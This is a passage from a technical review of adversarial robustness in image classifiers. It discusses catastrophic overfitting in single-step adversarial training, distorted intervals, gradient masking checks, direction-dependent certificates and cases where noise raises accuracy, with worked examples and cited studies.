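The reference value may also represent random noise poorly. Pure noise has a component along v with standard deviation 1, and at the reference value on ImageNet the lean shifts that component by nearly 20 standard deviations, so a random draw would practically never lean that far. Rossolini's evidence for the value is a rank correlation between images' risk at a given κ and their risk under pure noise. The correlation is still relatively high at the reference value but falls quickly beyond it. This supports using the measure to rank images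 by their vulnerability to noise, but not treating 1.5 per cent as an estimate of how often random noise causes an error.

At κ = 5 and L-infinity size 8/255, the images on which nearly every draw caused an error were mostly ones where the model had low confidence, meaning it gave its predicted class a low probability on the untouched image. At κ = 50, they included many high-confidence images. A confident prediction may therefore be fairly safe against noise even when an attack can easily change it.

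### Reversing a perturbation

Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, found that for many directions, adding a pattern to an image and subtracting it had the same effect on the class predicted by trained convolutional networks. If the decision boundary were flat, a perturbation and its reverse couldn't both cause an error.

They found these directions from the curvature of the decision boundary. For each class, they took images that the network assigned to other classes and moved each one to the nearby boundary with DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. They measured the boundary's curvature at each point, averaged the measurements over images, and sorted the directions from most positive to most negative curvature. They then added each direction to images in varying amounts and recorded the class scores.

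Moving images either way along the most positively curved directions took them into the class, while moving them either way along the most negatively curved directions took them out of it. The flattest directions had almost no effect over a wide range of sizes. In one network trained on CIFAR-10, adding or subtracting the same pattern of faint gashes changed the classification of an image from bird to frog.

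The scores along these directions were roughly symmetric about a point and usually rose or fell steadily on each side of it. Their shape changed little between images. Jetley and colleagues attribute the symmetry to differences in contrast. A black bird and a white bird against a blue sky are both birds, so a useful detector of bird-like patterns has to ignore the sign of the contrast. Networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with fixed contrast, don't always show this symmetry.

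Reversing a perturbation's sign can make it harmless at a small size but not at a larger one, because the network's predictions may be symmetric about a point other than the original image. Let c be the amount of a pattern already in the image, and suppose that a network predicts "frog" whenever c is above 2 or below −2. A bird image with c = 0.5 becomes a frog if someone adds more than 1.5 of the pattern or subtracts more than 2.5. A perturbation of size 2 therefore causes an error only when it is added, while one of size 3 causes an error with either sign.

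For a frog image with c = 2.5, adding the pattern never causes an error. Subtracting it causes an error at sizes from 0.5 to 4.5. Beyond 4.5, the pattern is strong again but with its contrast inverted, and the network correctly predicts "frog". Symmetric scores can therefore split a class region into separate pieces and produce the same sequence of correct, incorrect, then correct predictions as the disc.

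This example is much simpler than a real network. Jetley and colleagues mostly report medians and proportions over whole datasets, and they tested networks from 2018 or earlier. Their results make sign-independent harm plausible at larger sizes, but they don't show how large a reversed attack must be to succeed on a particular image. For a small enough perturbation of a smooth score with a nonzero gradient, reversing the sign always reverses the effect.

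Jetley and colleagues also found that networks are vulnerable along the same directions they use to classify. They kept only the part of each image lying in a chosen set of directions. With a relatively small number of the most curved directions, the networks often came close to their full accuracy. The flattest directions were far less useful. Attack perturbations also lay mostly in the directions useful for classification, and DeepFool needed larger perturbations when it was confined to the less useful ones.

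A defender might therefore try to discard the vulnerable directions. Jetley and colleagues tested a version of this on AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, by shrinking 2,000 images and enlarging them back to 227 by 227 pixels. This removes fine detail. They attacked the original network with DeepFool, put the attacked images through the same resizing and multiplied the perturbations by different factors:

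| Images shrunk to | Accuracy without attack | Predictions changed by the original attack | By twice the attack | By ten times the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 227 (no change) | 57.75% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 200 | 55.80% | 32.75% | 77.25% | 97.65% |
| 150 | 53.50% | 35.55% | 58.35% | 95.65% |
| 100 | 48.10% | 41.65% | 49.25% | 88.30% |

Shrinking the images to 200 pixels seems to block two thirds of the attacks and lowers accuracy by about two points. But a perturbation ten times as large, still only about 2 per cent of the image's L2 norm, changes nearly every prediction. Jetley and colleagues compared each prediction with the one for the original image, so the percentages also include predictions changed by resizing alone. That probably explains why the original attack appears to do better at 100 pixels than at 200.

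Jetley and colleagues conclude that accuracy and vulnerability are intertwined in these networks. Their experiments support this for networks that keep using the same features, but don't rule out a network that classifies equally well with different ones. They themselves call for a more fundamental change in how networks use features.

### Waves of different spatial frequency

Unlike many of the directions in these experiments, Fourier waves have a simple description. A wave of low spatial frequency changes an image's brightness gradually across its whole width, while a wave of high frequency alternates between light and dark every pixel or two. Any image is a sum of such waves, and two waves of different frequency can have the same L2 size.

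*On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks to the Directions of Fourier Basis Functions* (Tsuzuku and Sato, 2019) gives a reason to expect convolutional networks to be sensitive to these directions. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position. If the image wraps around at its edges, the filter changes a wave's height and may shift it, but keeps its frequency the same.

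Take a filter that replaces each pixel with half its own value plus a quarter of each of its two neighbours' values. It multiplies the height of a wave of frequency f, measured in cycles per pixel, by

½ + ½cos(2πf).

The filter multiplies a constant change in brightness by 1, a wave that repeats every four pixels by ½, and a wave that alternates at every pixel by 0. After three such layers, the constant change is unchanged in size, the four-pixel wave is an eighth of its original height, and the alternating wave is gone. A filter that subtracts the neighbours instead of adding them keeps the alternating wave and removes the constant change, so the damaging frequencies depend on what the network has learned.

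The calculation is exact only for a linear network with a single channel. Real networks have many channels and set negative values to zero between layers, which mixes frequencies. Tsuzuku and Sato therefore ran tests on trained networks, which confirmed the sensitivity. They also used it to build perturbations that each work on many images, without access to the network's gradients.

Yin, Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, added one wave at a time to all the test images, always at the same L2 size, and recorded the error rate for each frequency. A CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Training on images with Gaussian noise, or adversarial training, made networks much more robust at high frequencies but could make them less robust to changes concentrated at low frequencies. Which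 of two models is more robust at the same perturbation size can therefore depend on the frequency.

Waves also help explain why a perturbation and its reverse can have similar effects. Reversing a wave's sign is the same as moving it by half a wavelength. If a network treats patterns roughly alike wherever they occur in an image, a wave and its reverse should cause about the same number of errors over many images. A constant change in brightness is the exception, because no shift turns brightening into darkening.

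More recent work suggests that sensitivity to frequency also matters for transformers. *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models* (Amerehi and Healy, 2025) describes attacks that exploit vision transformers' reliance on low-frequency components. It tests purification, a defence in which a generative model cleans the image before the classifier receives it, and finds it effective against distortions from low to high frequencies. The purification model is trained separately from the classifier and without assumptions about the attack, which may be why it works across this range. These results evaluate a defence, so they don't replace measuring how a current classifier's errors vary with frequency at a fixed perturbation size.

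### Perturbations that help the model

An attack raises the model's loss. The same search can lower it instead, for example by taking the FGSM step with a minus sign. The linear classifier from the end of the star-shape discussion, with a margin of 1 on 90 per cent of inputs and −0.02 on the rest, shows how far apart the results can be. Its accuracy at three L2 sizes is as follows:

| Size | Every input moves in its most helpful direction | Random directions | Every input moves in its most harmful direction |
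|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| 1.1 | 100% | 91.6% | 0% |
| 55 | 100% | 81% | 0% |

A perturbation of size 1.1 can result in an accuracy of 0 or 100 per cent, depending only on its direction. Random noise of the same size changes accuracy by less than two percentage points.

The counterpart to worst-case accuracy is best-case accuracy, the share of inputs that the classifier gets right under at least one perturbation within the budget. Best-case accuracy cannot fall as the budget grows, because a larger budget includes every perturbation that a smaller one allows. For any rule that gives each input one perturbation of size r, fixed-size accuracy lies between worst-case and best-case accuracy at budget r. When those two are far apart, accuracy in one direction is weak evidence of accuracy in the others.

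In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest perturbation that would make a network predict a chosen class. According to Jetley and colleagues, Szegedy's group found a small one at every point they tried, for every network they tested. If the chosen class is the true class of a misclassified image, the same kind of search finds a perturbation that corrects the error.

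In *Unadversarial Examples*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) optimised patches and surface textures so that a network would classify the objects carrying them with high confidence. The designs improved recognition on standard image benchmarks, in simulated scenes and on physical objects, including under poor conditions such as bad weather. A patch covers few pixels but can change them by any amount, so it may be very large in the L-infinity norm. The gain depends on control over the object's appearance, which a person photographing a wild bird doesn't have.

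Helpful perturbations can also conceal a bad model. In *With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?*, Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022) use the term "hypocritical" for a misclassified input that has been perturbed so that the model classifies it correctly. Someone who controls the test images could use such inputs to get a substandard model through an evaluation, even though it would fail on ordinary images. Tao and colleagues found that many kinds of substandard model were vulnerable to this on several datasets. A high score on slightly altered images is therefore weak evidence that a model is good, unless the evaluator knows who chose the alterations.

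### Transformed attack perturbations

Amerehi and Healy (2025) report in *Robust Image Classifiers Fail under Shifted Adversarial Perturbations* that slightly changing the direction of an attack perturbation can strengthen it. They compute an ordinary FGSM perturbation, transform it slightly, and add it to the untransformed image. Models that resist standard FGSM were vulnerable to this variant, including models that resist AutoAttack, a much stronger combination of attacks.

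Some transformations change a perturbation's direction but not its size. For example, shifting it a few pixels to the right, with wraparound at the edge, only rearranges its values, so L2, L-infinity and all other Lp norms stay the same. Other transformations, such as enlarging the pattern or blending neighbouring values, can change the size.

If the transformed perturbation stays within the budget that AutoAttack used, every new error it causes is one that AutoAttack missed, and the reported worst-case accuracy was too high. If it exceeds that budget, AutoAttack's figure may be correct, and the experiment has found a weakness to larger perturbations. Amerehi and Healy argue that defences may generalise poorly beyond the attacks they assume and that narrow evaluations can inflate their scores. Their argument would hold in either case, but only the first would be clean evidence that direction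 matters at a fixed size.

### Certificates with different sizes in different directions

An experiment tests a limited number of directions, whereas a certificate is a proof that no perturbation in a stated set can change the prediction. Most certificates cover a ball, which allows perturbations of the same size in every direction, so its radius can't exceed the distance to the nearest decision boundary. A certificate with another shape can allow much larger perturbations in directions where the boundary is far away.

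The disc shows how this can work. Let f(x) be the distance from x to the origin minus 1, so that the model is correct where f is positive. This function is convex, which means that it never falls below its tangent plane:

f(x + δ) ≥ f(x) + g·δ,

where g is the gradient of f at x and δ is the perturbation. An error requires f(x + δ) to be zero or less, so it can only happen if g·δ ≤ −f(x). All other perturbations are safe.

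For the input at (−2, 0), f is 1 and g is (−1, 0), so every perturbation that moves the input less than 1 to the right is safe. A round certificate allows perturbations of size 1 in all directions. The new certificate allows size 1 directly to the right, 1.06 at 20 degrees from the axis, 2 at 60 degrees, and any size from 90 degrees onwards. These limits are still conservative, since the first error at 20 degrees comes at size 1.15, and at 60 degrees the input never reaches the disc.

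In *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks*, Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues (2023) build classifiers for which an inequality of this kind holds. They call the robustness asymmetric because they certify only one of the two classes, the sensitive one. In spam filtering, the sensitive class is spam, since an attacker wants spam labeled as legitimate and has no use for the opposite error. The published certificates are radii in a chosen norm, but if the score is convex in the input itself, the same inequality also gives the larger, direction-dependent set.

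If the score is convex, the points where it is zero or less form a convex region, so a straight line can enter and leave it only once. As an input of the sensitive class moves along a ray, its prediction may therefore go from right to wrong and back to right, as it does on the disc, but after that it stays right.

Another method, randomised smoothing, works for any classifier. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an input and returns the class the model predicts most often. If the noise has standard deviation σ in every direction and the winning class has a probability p above one half, no perturbation of L2 size below σΦ⁻¹(p) can change the smoothed prediction, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With p = 0.99 and σ = 0.25, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and this certified bound is 0.58.

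The noise can also have a different standard deviation σᵢ in each dimension i. Dividing each dimension by its own σᵢ turns the noise back into standard Gaussian noise, so the ordinary proof applies in the rescaled space. In the original space, it covers every perturbation for which

Σ(δᵢ/σᵢ)² < Φ⁻¹(p)².

This set is an ellipsoid. If p is still 0.99, the certified size is 0.23 along a sensitive dimension with σᵢ = 0.1 and 2.33 along a harmless one with σᵢ = 1. In *ANCER*, Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues (2021) choose the shape for each input to maximize the certified volume. Even with a larger volume, the ellipsoid may allow smaller perturbations than the ball in some directions.

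These methods fit the certificate to the classifier. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Image Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar et al., 2025) instead changes how a perturbation's size is defined. It replaces the norm with a threat function d(x, δ), which measures how close a perturbation δ comes to changing the true label of a particular input x. The paper's version, projected displacement, uses training images to find directions that would eventually change an image's true class, and assigns a high threat to perturbations that move far along one of them. Blur or noise can therefore have a large norm but a small threat.

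For any threshold ε, the allowed perturbations are those with d(x, δ) ≤ ε. As with norm budgets, a larger ε allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, so worst-case accuracy still can't rise as ε grows. But two perturbations with the same L2 size can fall on opposite sides of the threshold, and a perturbation with a larger L2 size can have a smaller threat value d(x, δ).

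## Experiments in which a smaller attack succeeds and a larger one fails

Researchers can test whether a larger perturbation does less harm by keeping its direction fixed and changing only its size. The clearest cases come from a training failure called catastrophic overfitting. It occurs mainly in adversarial training with a single-step attack such as FGSM, which takes much less computation than training with PGD. At first the network becomes more robust to both attacks. Then, often within one epoch (one pass through the training data), its accuracy against PGD falls to about zero, while its accuracy against FGSM rises, sometimes towards 100 per cent.

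In *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization*, Li and Yu (2022) trained a CIFAR-10 network with FGSM. It classified 88.6 per cent of test images correctly when they were unperturbed, 78.4 per cent under FGSM and none under PGD. PGD must therefore have found errors that FGSM missed. Those errors could lie in other directions, or in FGSM's direction but closer to the original image. Only the second kind would show a smaller perturbation succeeding where a larger one fails.

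*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) reported that networks trained on FGSM images could be more accurate on FGSM images than on unperturbed ones. It called this effect label leaking, because FGSM uses the true label to compute the perturbation, which may then reveal the label. *Gray-box Adversarial Training* (2018) describes label leaking as higher accuracy under larger perturbations than under smaller ones.

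### The distorted interval

Kim, Lee and Lee (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, looked for errors along the attack's direction. They trained a convolutional network, PreAct ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. They used fast adversarial training, in which the attack is a version of FGSM that starts from a random point within the budget.

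In epoch 71, after 240 batches of images, accuracy against seven-step PGD began to fall rapidly while accuracy against FGSM rose. PGD's perturbations became smaller on average, although it could still use the full budget. The squared length of the loss gradient at the images peaked at about 35 times its earlier value. The smaller perturbations and the larger gradient both suggest that the model had begun to misclassify inputs close to the images.

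Plots of the loss around a picture of a dog showed that the network classified the original picture correctly, misclassified it at some intermediate sizes of the FGSM perturbation, and classified it correctly again at the full size. Kim and colleagues call the range of sizes that cause misclassification a distorted interval. The same sequence occurs on the disc.

They measured how common these intervals were as follows:

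1. Take the images that the model classifies correctly both untouched and after the full perturbation, ε · sign(gradient).
2. Multiply the perturbation by a factor k between 0 and 1, and check the prediction. Kim and colleagues tested 100 points per image.
3. Record the share of these images that the model misclassifies at one or more of the points. This share is the distortion.

Every image that counts towards the distortion has a non-monotonic ray, so the region of its true class isn't star-shaped about it. These rays lie within the budget of an ordinary robustness test, unlike most of the long lines between photographs in earlier studies of class regions. If the 100 points are evenly spaced, neighbouring ones differ by 0.08/255 per pixel value. A narrower interval can fall between two points and be missed, so the measured distortion is a lower bound.

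Distortion first appeared at epoch 22, just as PGD accuracy dropped sharply. The distortion disappeared at epoch 45, and robustness returned. After epoch 72 the network lost robustness again and never regained it. Two networks that Kim and colleagues trained with multi-step attacks had no distortion at any epoch.

The timing matches partly because high distortion guarantees low worst-case accuracy. If d is the distortion and s is the share of all images that pass step 1, worst-case accuracy can't exceed 1 − ds, because each distorted image has an error within the budget. With d = 0.9 and s = 0.95, the limit is 14.5 per cent. This network was also robust whenever distortion was absent, which is more informative because the arithmetic doesn't require it.

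### Why training at one size can produce the interval

FGSM is based on a linear approximation of the loss. If the loss is linear, the full step raises it by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, which is the largest increase possible within the budget. Training against the full step would then also protect against smaller steps. But if the loss curves, it may peak partway along the step, at a point this training doesn't include.

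Suppose there are two classes and the loss is the usual cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true class. The model then makes an error wherever the loss is above ln 2, or about 0.69. Let the loss along the attack direction be 0.2 + k, where k is the fraction of the full perturbation. The network could lower its loss at k = 1 by bending this line into the curve 0.2 + 8k(1 − k):

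| | Straight line | Curve |
|---|---|---|
| Loss at full size, where training takes place | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Highest loss along the ray | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| Slope at the untouched image | 1 | 8 |
| Sizes that cause an error | above 49% of full size | from 7% to 93% of full size |

The training loss falls by one point while the worst loss on the ray rises by the same amount. The slope at the image also grows, as the gradient did in the real network.

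Starting from a random point doesn't solve the problem. In the usual version of fast adversarial training, each pixel value starts at a random offset between −ε and ε, moves 1.25ε in the direction of the gradient's sign, and is clipped to the limit if it goes past. Five in eight pixel values then end at the limit, and every one ends at least a quarter of ε from its original value, so training doesn't include the points closest to the image.

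Huang, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size*, found the same shape after causing a collapse by enlarging the training step to 14/255. The average loss over the tenth of training images with the largest gradients peaked in the middle of the budget. The loss surface was less distorted for the tenth with the smallest gradients.

### Checking intermediate sizes

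If the fixed perturbation size causes the collapse, changing it should prevent the collapse. Kim and colleagues kept the single-step direction but divided each perturbation into c equal parts and checked the prediction at every division. They trained on the smallest size that caused an error, or on the full perturbation if none did. If the model was already wrong at the starting point, they used no added perturbation. The check needs only predictions, so it takes less compute than calculating more gradients.

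These are the average results on CIFAR-10 test images over three runs. The transfer attack uses PGD images made for a different network.

| Training method | Untouched | FGSM | 50-step PGD | Transfer attack | AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast adversarial training | 84.5% | 95.1% | 0.1% | 80.8% | 0.0% | 3.2 hours |
| The same with three checks (c = 3) | 87.7% | 50.5% | 33.9% | 86.7% | 32.3% | 3.9 hours |
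| Seven-step PGD training | 84.4% | 51.5% | 40.5% | 83.8% | 39.4% | 11.1 hours |

The checks prevented the collapse, although the network remained about seven points less robust than one trained with seven-step PGD.

The checks made the perturbations smaller, especially early in training, but they helped because they chose the size for each image. When Kim and colleagues gave ordinary fast adversarial training the same average perturbation size in each epoch but applied it equally to every image, the network still collapsed.

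The collapsed networks were also about 11 points more accurate on FGSM images than on untouched ones, even though FGSM is designed to raise the loss. When Kim and colleagues attacked only the images that the networks already classified correctly, accuracy was 84.4 per cent, almost the same as without an attack. Full-size FGSM therefore did almost no harm to those images, and the gain came from correcting images that the networks had misclassified.

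### Accuracy at 20, 60 and 100 per cent of the attack

The distortion measure counts images with an error at any smaller size, so it doesn't give the accuracy at a particular size. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, measured accuracy at particular sizes on CIFAR-10 test images. They trained the same type of network with plain FGSM at 8/255, and it collapsed at around epoch 13.

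At epochs 12 and 13, longer FGSM perturbations reduced accuracy more than shorter ones. At epochs 14 and 15, accuracy was lowest at about 20 per cent of the full length, or 1.6/255 per pixel value, and rose as the perturbation grew further. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli also compared perturbations at 20, 60 and 100 per cent of full length throughout training, and after the collapse those at 20 per cent always reduced accuracy the most.

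This is a real non-monotonic effect, because the perturbation to each image has the same direction at every length, and a change of at most 8/255 per pixel value is too small to alter what the image shows. The effect also occurs on test images, whereas Kim and colleagues tracked distortion on training batches.

To see the order of events, Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli resumed training from epoch 12 and tested the network at intervals over the next 784 batches:

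| Batches | Accuracy against ten-step PGD | Effect of FGSM perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 140 | Network still robust | Larger ones do more harm |
| 140 to 392 | Falls to zero | Accuracy rises at all three lengths, to almost the same level |
| 392 to 784 | Stays at zero | Accuracy at 20 per cent length falls, so smaller ones do more harm |

The network lost its robustness before smaller perturbations became more harmful than larger ones. In the middle stage, FGSM's direction seems to have become ineffective at every length, while PGD found errors in other directions. Kim and colleagues, by contrast, saw distortion rise as robustness began to collapse. The difference may come from the measurements, since testing three lengths can miss a narrow interval that testing 100 points would catch, or from the training attack, since only Kim and colleagues used a random start.

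Another of Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli's experiments shows that a network can collapse without this reversal. They trained a network with single-step DeepFool, which moves each image just past the estimated decision boundary, so the length of the perturbation varies from image to image. Accuracy against PGD began to fall at around epoch 36 and reached zero at around epoch 65, but larger perturbations along the training attack's direction still did more harm than smaller ones. The training attack failed because its perturbations had become too short.

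In FGSM training too, the direction of a perturbation matters as well as its size. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli took perturbations from FGSM with a random start and a small step, then stretched them to the same L2 length as plain FGSM's. The stretched perturbations pointed further from the sign of the gradient and closer to the random start. At a budget of 8/255, training with plain FGSM collapsed, but training with the stretched perturbations didn't for steps of up to three quarters of ε. By contrast, Kim and colleagues concluded that the problem was the fixed size of the perturbations and not their direction.

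*Adaptive Norm Selection Prevents Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Mehouachi and Jabari) reports that with small perturbations the collapse occurs mostly under the L-infinity norm and much less under L2. L2 training may therefore not produce the same reversal.

### What causes the collapse

In most explanations, a collapsed network's loss is strongly curved near its training images. Li and Yu found that the gap between the actual loss and FGSM's straight-line estimate jumped at the moment of collapse. However, *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting* (Sivashankar, 2021) found with a simple network that keeping the loss nearly linear may be enough to prevent the collapse but isn't necessary. Curvature describes the collapsed state well but doesn't explain why training suddenly reaches it.

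*A Training-Dynamics View of Catastrophic Overfitting*, from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, attributes the collapse to rapid growth of the mixed Hessian. A mixed Hessian is normally a matrix of second derivatives, each taken once with respect to one set of variables and once with respect to another. In adversarial training, the natural sets are the input x and the network's weights θ:

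M = ∂²L/∂x∂θ.

If an update changes the weights by a small amount Δθ, the input gradient changes by about MΔθ. FGSM takes its direction from that gradient, so when M is large, even a small update can redirect the attack. This would help explain why the collapse is so sudden.

The paper adds a penalty based on KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. With this penalty, single-step training matched or exceeded the robustness of multi-step training. The penalty also improved multi-step training. But a successful remedy is only indirect evidence for a cause, and several quite different remedies work. For example, Huang and colleagues prevented the collapse by using smaller steps for images with larger gradients.

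The mixed-Hessian account is compatible with the distorted interval, because it describes how quickly training changes the attack, while the interval describes where the resulting errors lie. The two explanations differ on the root cause, which Kim and colleagues identify as a fixed perturbation size and the 2026 paper identifies as an unstable training process. The DeepFool result is evidence for a broader cause than fixed size, but it doesn't show that the cause is the mixed Hessian.

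Pan (2026) offers another explanation in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*. Over just 100 batches, a network's accuracy against ten-step PGD fell from 44 to 11 per cent, while its accuracy on unperturbed images rose from 73 to 80 per cent. A running average of its weights stayed robust. Pan then moved in small steps from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones, recomputing the training attack at each step. The training loss stayed within 7.5 per cent of its usual level, but robustness fell by 69 to 77 per cent. Pan concludes that the weights drift in directions that barely affect the training loss, so training does not correct the drift.

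This supports the idea that FGSM training can't detect the errors it creates. It is harder to reconcile with the example of the bent loss curve, where fitting the full-size point lowers the training loss, because Pan found no such improvement. That evidence isn't decisive, because Pan trained with strong label smoothing, which penalizes full confidence and keeps the loss well above zero. A gain at the full-size point would therefore be harder to detect.

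Pan's measurements also suggest that the collapse is more gradual than it looks. The cosine between the directions of the training attack and PGD fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches before robustness dropped. A growing mixed Hessian could cause such a change in direction, so drift and instability may be parts of the same process.

*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a modern counterpart to label leaking. It compares the collapse to a backdoor, where a network learns to associate a hidden pattern, or trigger, with a class. On this account, FGSM perturbations contain patterns that reveal the true class. When Zhao and colleagues penalised patterns shared by perturbations of the same class, training at 16/255 no longer collapsed, and one CIFAR-10 network finished with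 34 per cent accuracy against ten-step PGD instead of zero.

The backdoor account explains particularly well how FGSM can correct wrong answers. But Zhao and colleagues found that perturbations from different classes became harder to tell apart after the collapse, which is odd if the perturbations carry clear class labels. To explain this, they suggest that the trigger is only a small part of each perturbation.

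### Gradient masking and checks on attacks

High accuracy against FGSM can also indicate gradient masking, where misleading gradients weaken the attack. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) interprets the failure of FGSM training as gradient masking. It found that FGSM raised the loss about as much as PGD did early in training, but raised it much less later. Pan also describes the end state as gradient masking.

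This reading is correct for worst-case accuracy, but the distorted interval is still real. The network correctly classifies the image perturbed by a full-size FGSM step and misclassifies some images perturbed by smaller steps in the same direction. As on the disc, the gradient points towards an error, but a full-size step overshoots it.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, list signs that an attack is failing because of masked gradients. They examined nine defences published at a 2018 conference and found that seven relied on misleading or unusable gradients. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially. Two of their checks concern the budget:

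- **A larger budget should increase the attack's success.** By the nested-sets argument, success against the worst case can't fall, and a much larger budget should bring many more errors.
- **An unbounded attack should succeed on every input.** If a model predicts at least two classes, there is always some point where it gives a label other than the true one. An attacker with no limit can move the input there.

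FGSM fails the first check on Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli's collapsed network because it lowers accuracy more at 20 per cent of the full perturbation length than at 100 per cent. It fails both checks on the disc. Neither check applies to accuracy measured at a fixed perturbation size. That accuracy may recover as the size grows.

Athalye and colleagues also list signs that come from comparing different attacks. A single-step attack shouldn't beat a multi-step one, an attack without access to the model's gradients shouldn't beat one with access, and random sampling shouldn't find errors where gradient-based attacks find none.

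An attack can pass the checks and still be weak. Its success rate may rise steadily to 100 per cent as the budget grows while it misses many errors at small budgets. Carlini and colleagues recommend adapting attacks to each defence, because standard attacks with default settings may fail against a new one. They also note that masking can defeat gradient-based attacks without reducing the set of perturbations that cause errors.

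Multi-step attacks can fail too. Pan tested a collapsed network with three PGD steps of 2/255 each, and its accuracy rose to 86 per cent, but ten-step PGD broke it. In another collapsed run, accuracy against ten-step PGD stayed high on the validation images even though the network had lost its robustness on the test images.

### Telling a safe zone from a failed search

When an attack succeeds at a small size but fails at a larger one, either the larger perturbation is harmless in that direction, or the attack changed direction and searched badly. An evaluator can tell which by scaling the successful perturbation to many sizes, from zero to the full budget, and checking the prediction at each. This scan uses no further gradients, so gradient masking can't affect the results.

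If the classifier's predictions along the ray go from correct to wrong and back to correct as the perturbation grows, the recovery is real. A scan can miss changes between the points it tests, as with the scan of 100 points per image. A correct prediction at the far end also applies only to that point, so the evaluator has to test nearby directions at the same perturbation size to find out whether it belongs to a wider region of correct predictions.

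The next step is to search the whole budget with attacks that don't rely on the model's gradients. One option is Square, a random-search attack included in AutoAttack. It changes square patches of the image and keeps the changes that bring the model closer to an error. Comparing the scan with these attacks separates several cases:

| Scan along the FGSM direction | Other attacks within the full budget | Interpretation |
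|---|---|---|
| Right at every size | Find an error | FGSM chose a harmless direction |
| Wrong at a smaller size, right at full size | Find an error | The recovery is real, but the input isn't robust |
| Wrong at a smaller size, right at full size | Find no error | The recovery is real, and the other attacks missed a known error |
| Right at every size | Find no error | The input may be robust, but both searches could have missed an error |

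Some gradient-free tests are too weak to reveal that a network isn't robust. Under the transfer attack, Kim and colleagues' collapsed networks kept 80.8 per cent accuracy, close to the 83.8 per cent of the networks trained with seven-step PGD. Under AutoAttack, the collapsed networks fell to 0.0 per cent and the PGD-trained networks to 39.4 per cent. Pan ran the complete AutoAttack suite on networks protected against collapse, and adding Square and another attack changed accuracy by at most 0.02 points. Such a small change makes masking less likely in those networks, though it doesn't prove they are robust.

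In Kim and colleagues' collapsed networks, fixed-size accuracy rises from 84.5 per cent on untouched images to 95.1 per cent under full-size FGSM, while worst-case accuracy at the same budget is about zero. The errors that Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli found at 1.6/255 also lower worst-case accuracy at every larger budget, even where fixed-size accuracy recovers.

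## Experiments in which random noise raises accuracy

Random noise can raise accuracy even though it is chosen without any information about the model. It did so for the linear classifier whose errors lay close to the boundary. Full-size FGSM also raised the accuracy of collapsed networks, but it took its direction from the model's gradient.

### Near misses and secure answers

Suppose that 60 per cent of a linear classifier's inputs have a margin of +3 and 40 per cent have a margin of −0.5. The second group are near misses, since the classifier gets them wrong by a small distance. If the noise has standard deviation σ along the weight direction, which is perpendicular to the boundary, accuracy is

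0.6 · Φ(3/σ) + 0.4 · Φ(−0.5/σ).

| σ | Secure answers that stay right | Near misses that become right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 16% | 66% |
| 1 | 99.9% | 31% | 72% |
| 1.4 | 98% | 36% | 73% |
| 3 | 84% | 43% | 68% |
| 10 | 62% | 48% | 56% |

At σ = 1, the noise is typically twice as large as a near miss's distance from the boundary but only a third as large as a secure answer's distance. It therefore corrects almost a third of the near misses and makes almost none of the secure answers wrong. Stronger noise starts to make secure answers wrong, but it can correct at most about half of the near misses, because half of all noise pushes a near miss further from the boundary.

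Whether random noise raises accuracy depends as much on how far inputs are from the decision boundary as on how many are misclassified. Inputs at the same distance from the boundary are equally likely to cross it, whichever side they start on. Noise can therefore correct more errors than it introduces only if misclassified inputs outnumber correctly classified ones at some distances. Ordinary training tends to remove such clusters of errors near the boundary, because moving the boundary past them often raises accuracy.

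### Stochastic resonance

Stochastic resonance is an improvement that occurs when noise lifts a signal over a threshold it is too weak to cross alone. *Harnessing the Power of Noise* (Abdolazimi, Jin et al., 2024) traces the concept to a 1981 explanation of the timing of ice ages. Performance typically rises with noise, peaks at an intermediate level and then falls.

Without noise, a detector that responds only to readings above 1 never responds to a signal of strength 0.8. With noise of standard deviation 0.5, it responds 34 per cent of the time when the signal is present and 2 per cent when it is absent. At a standard deviation of 5, the figures are 48 and 42 per cent, so a response provides almost no evidence of a signal.

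Noise can also preserve information that rounding would destroy. *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks* (2025) tested this on a network's weights instead of its inputs, adding uniform noise between −a and a to each weight and then keeping only the sign. A moderate amount of noise could raise the accuracy of these simplified networks. Much smaller amounts had no benefit, and much larger ones brought accuracy close to chance.

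The noise may help because the signs, averaged over many weights, keep some of the information about size that plain rounding discards. If a weight w lies between −a and a, its noisy version is positive with probability (1 + w/a)/2, so its average sign, counted as +1 or −1, is w/a.

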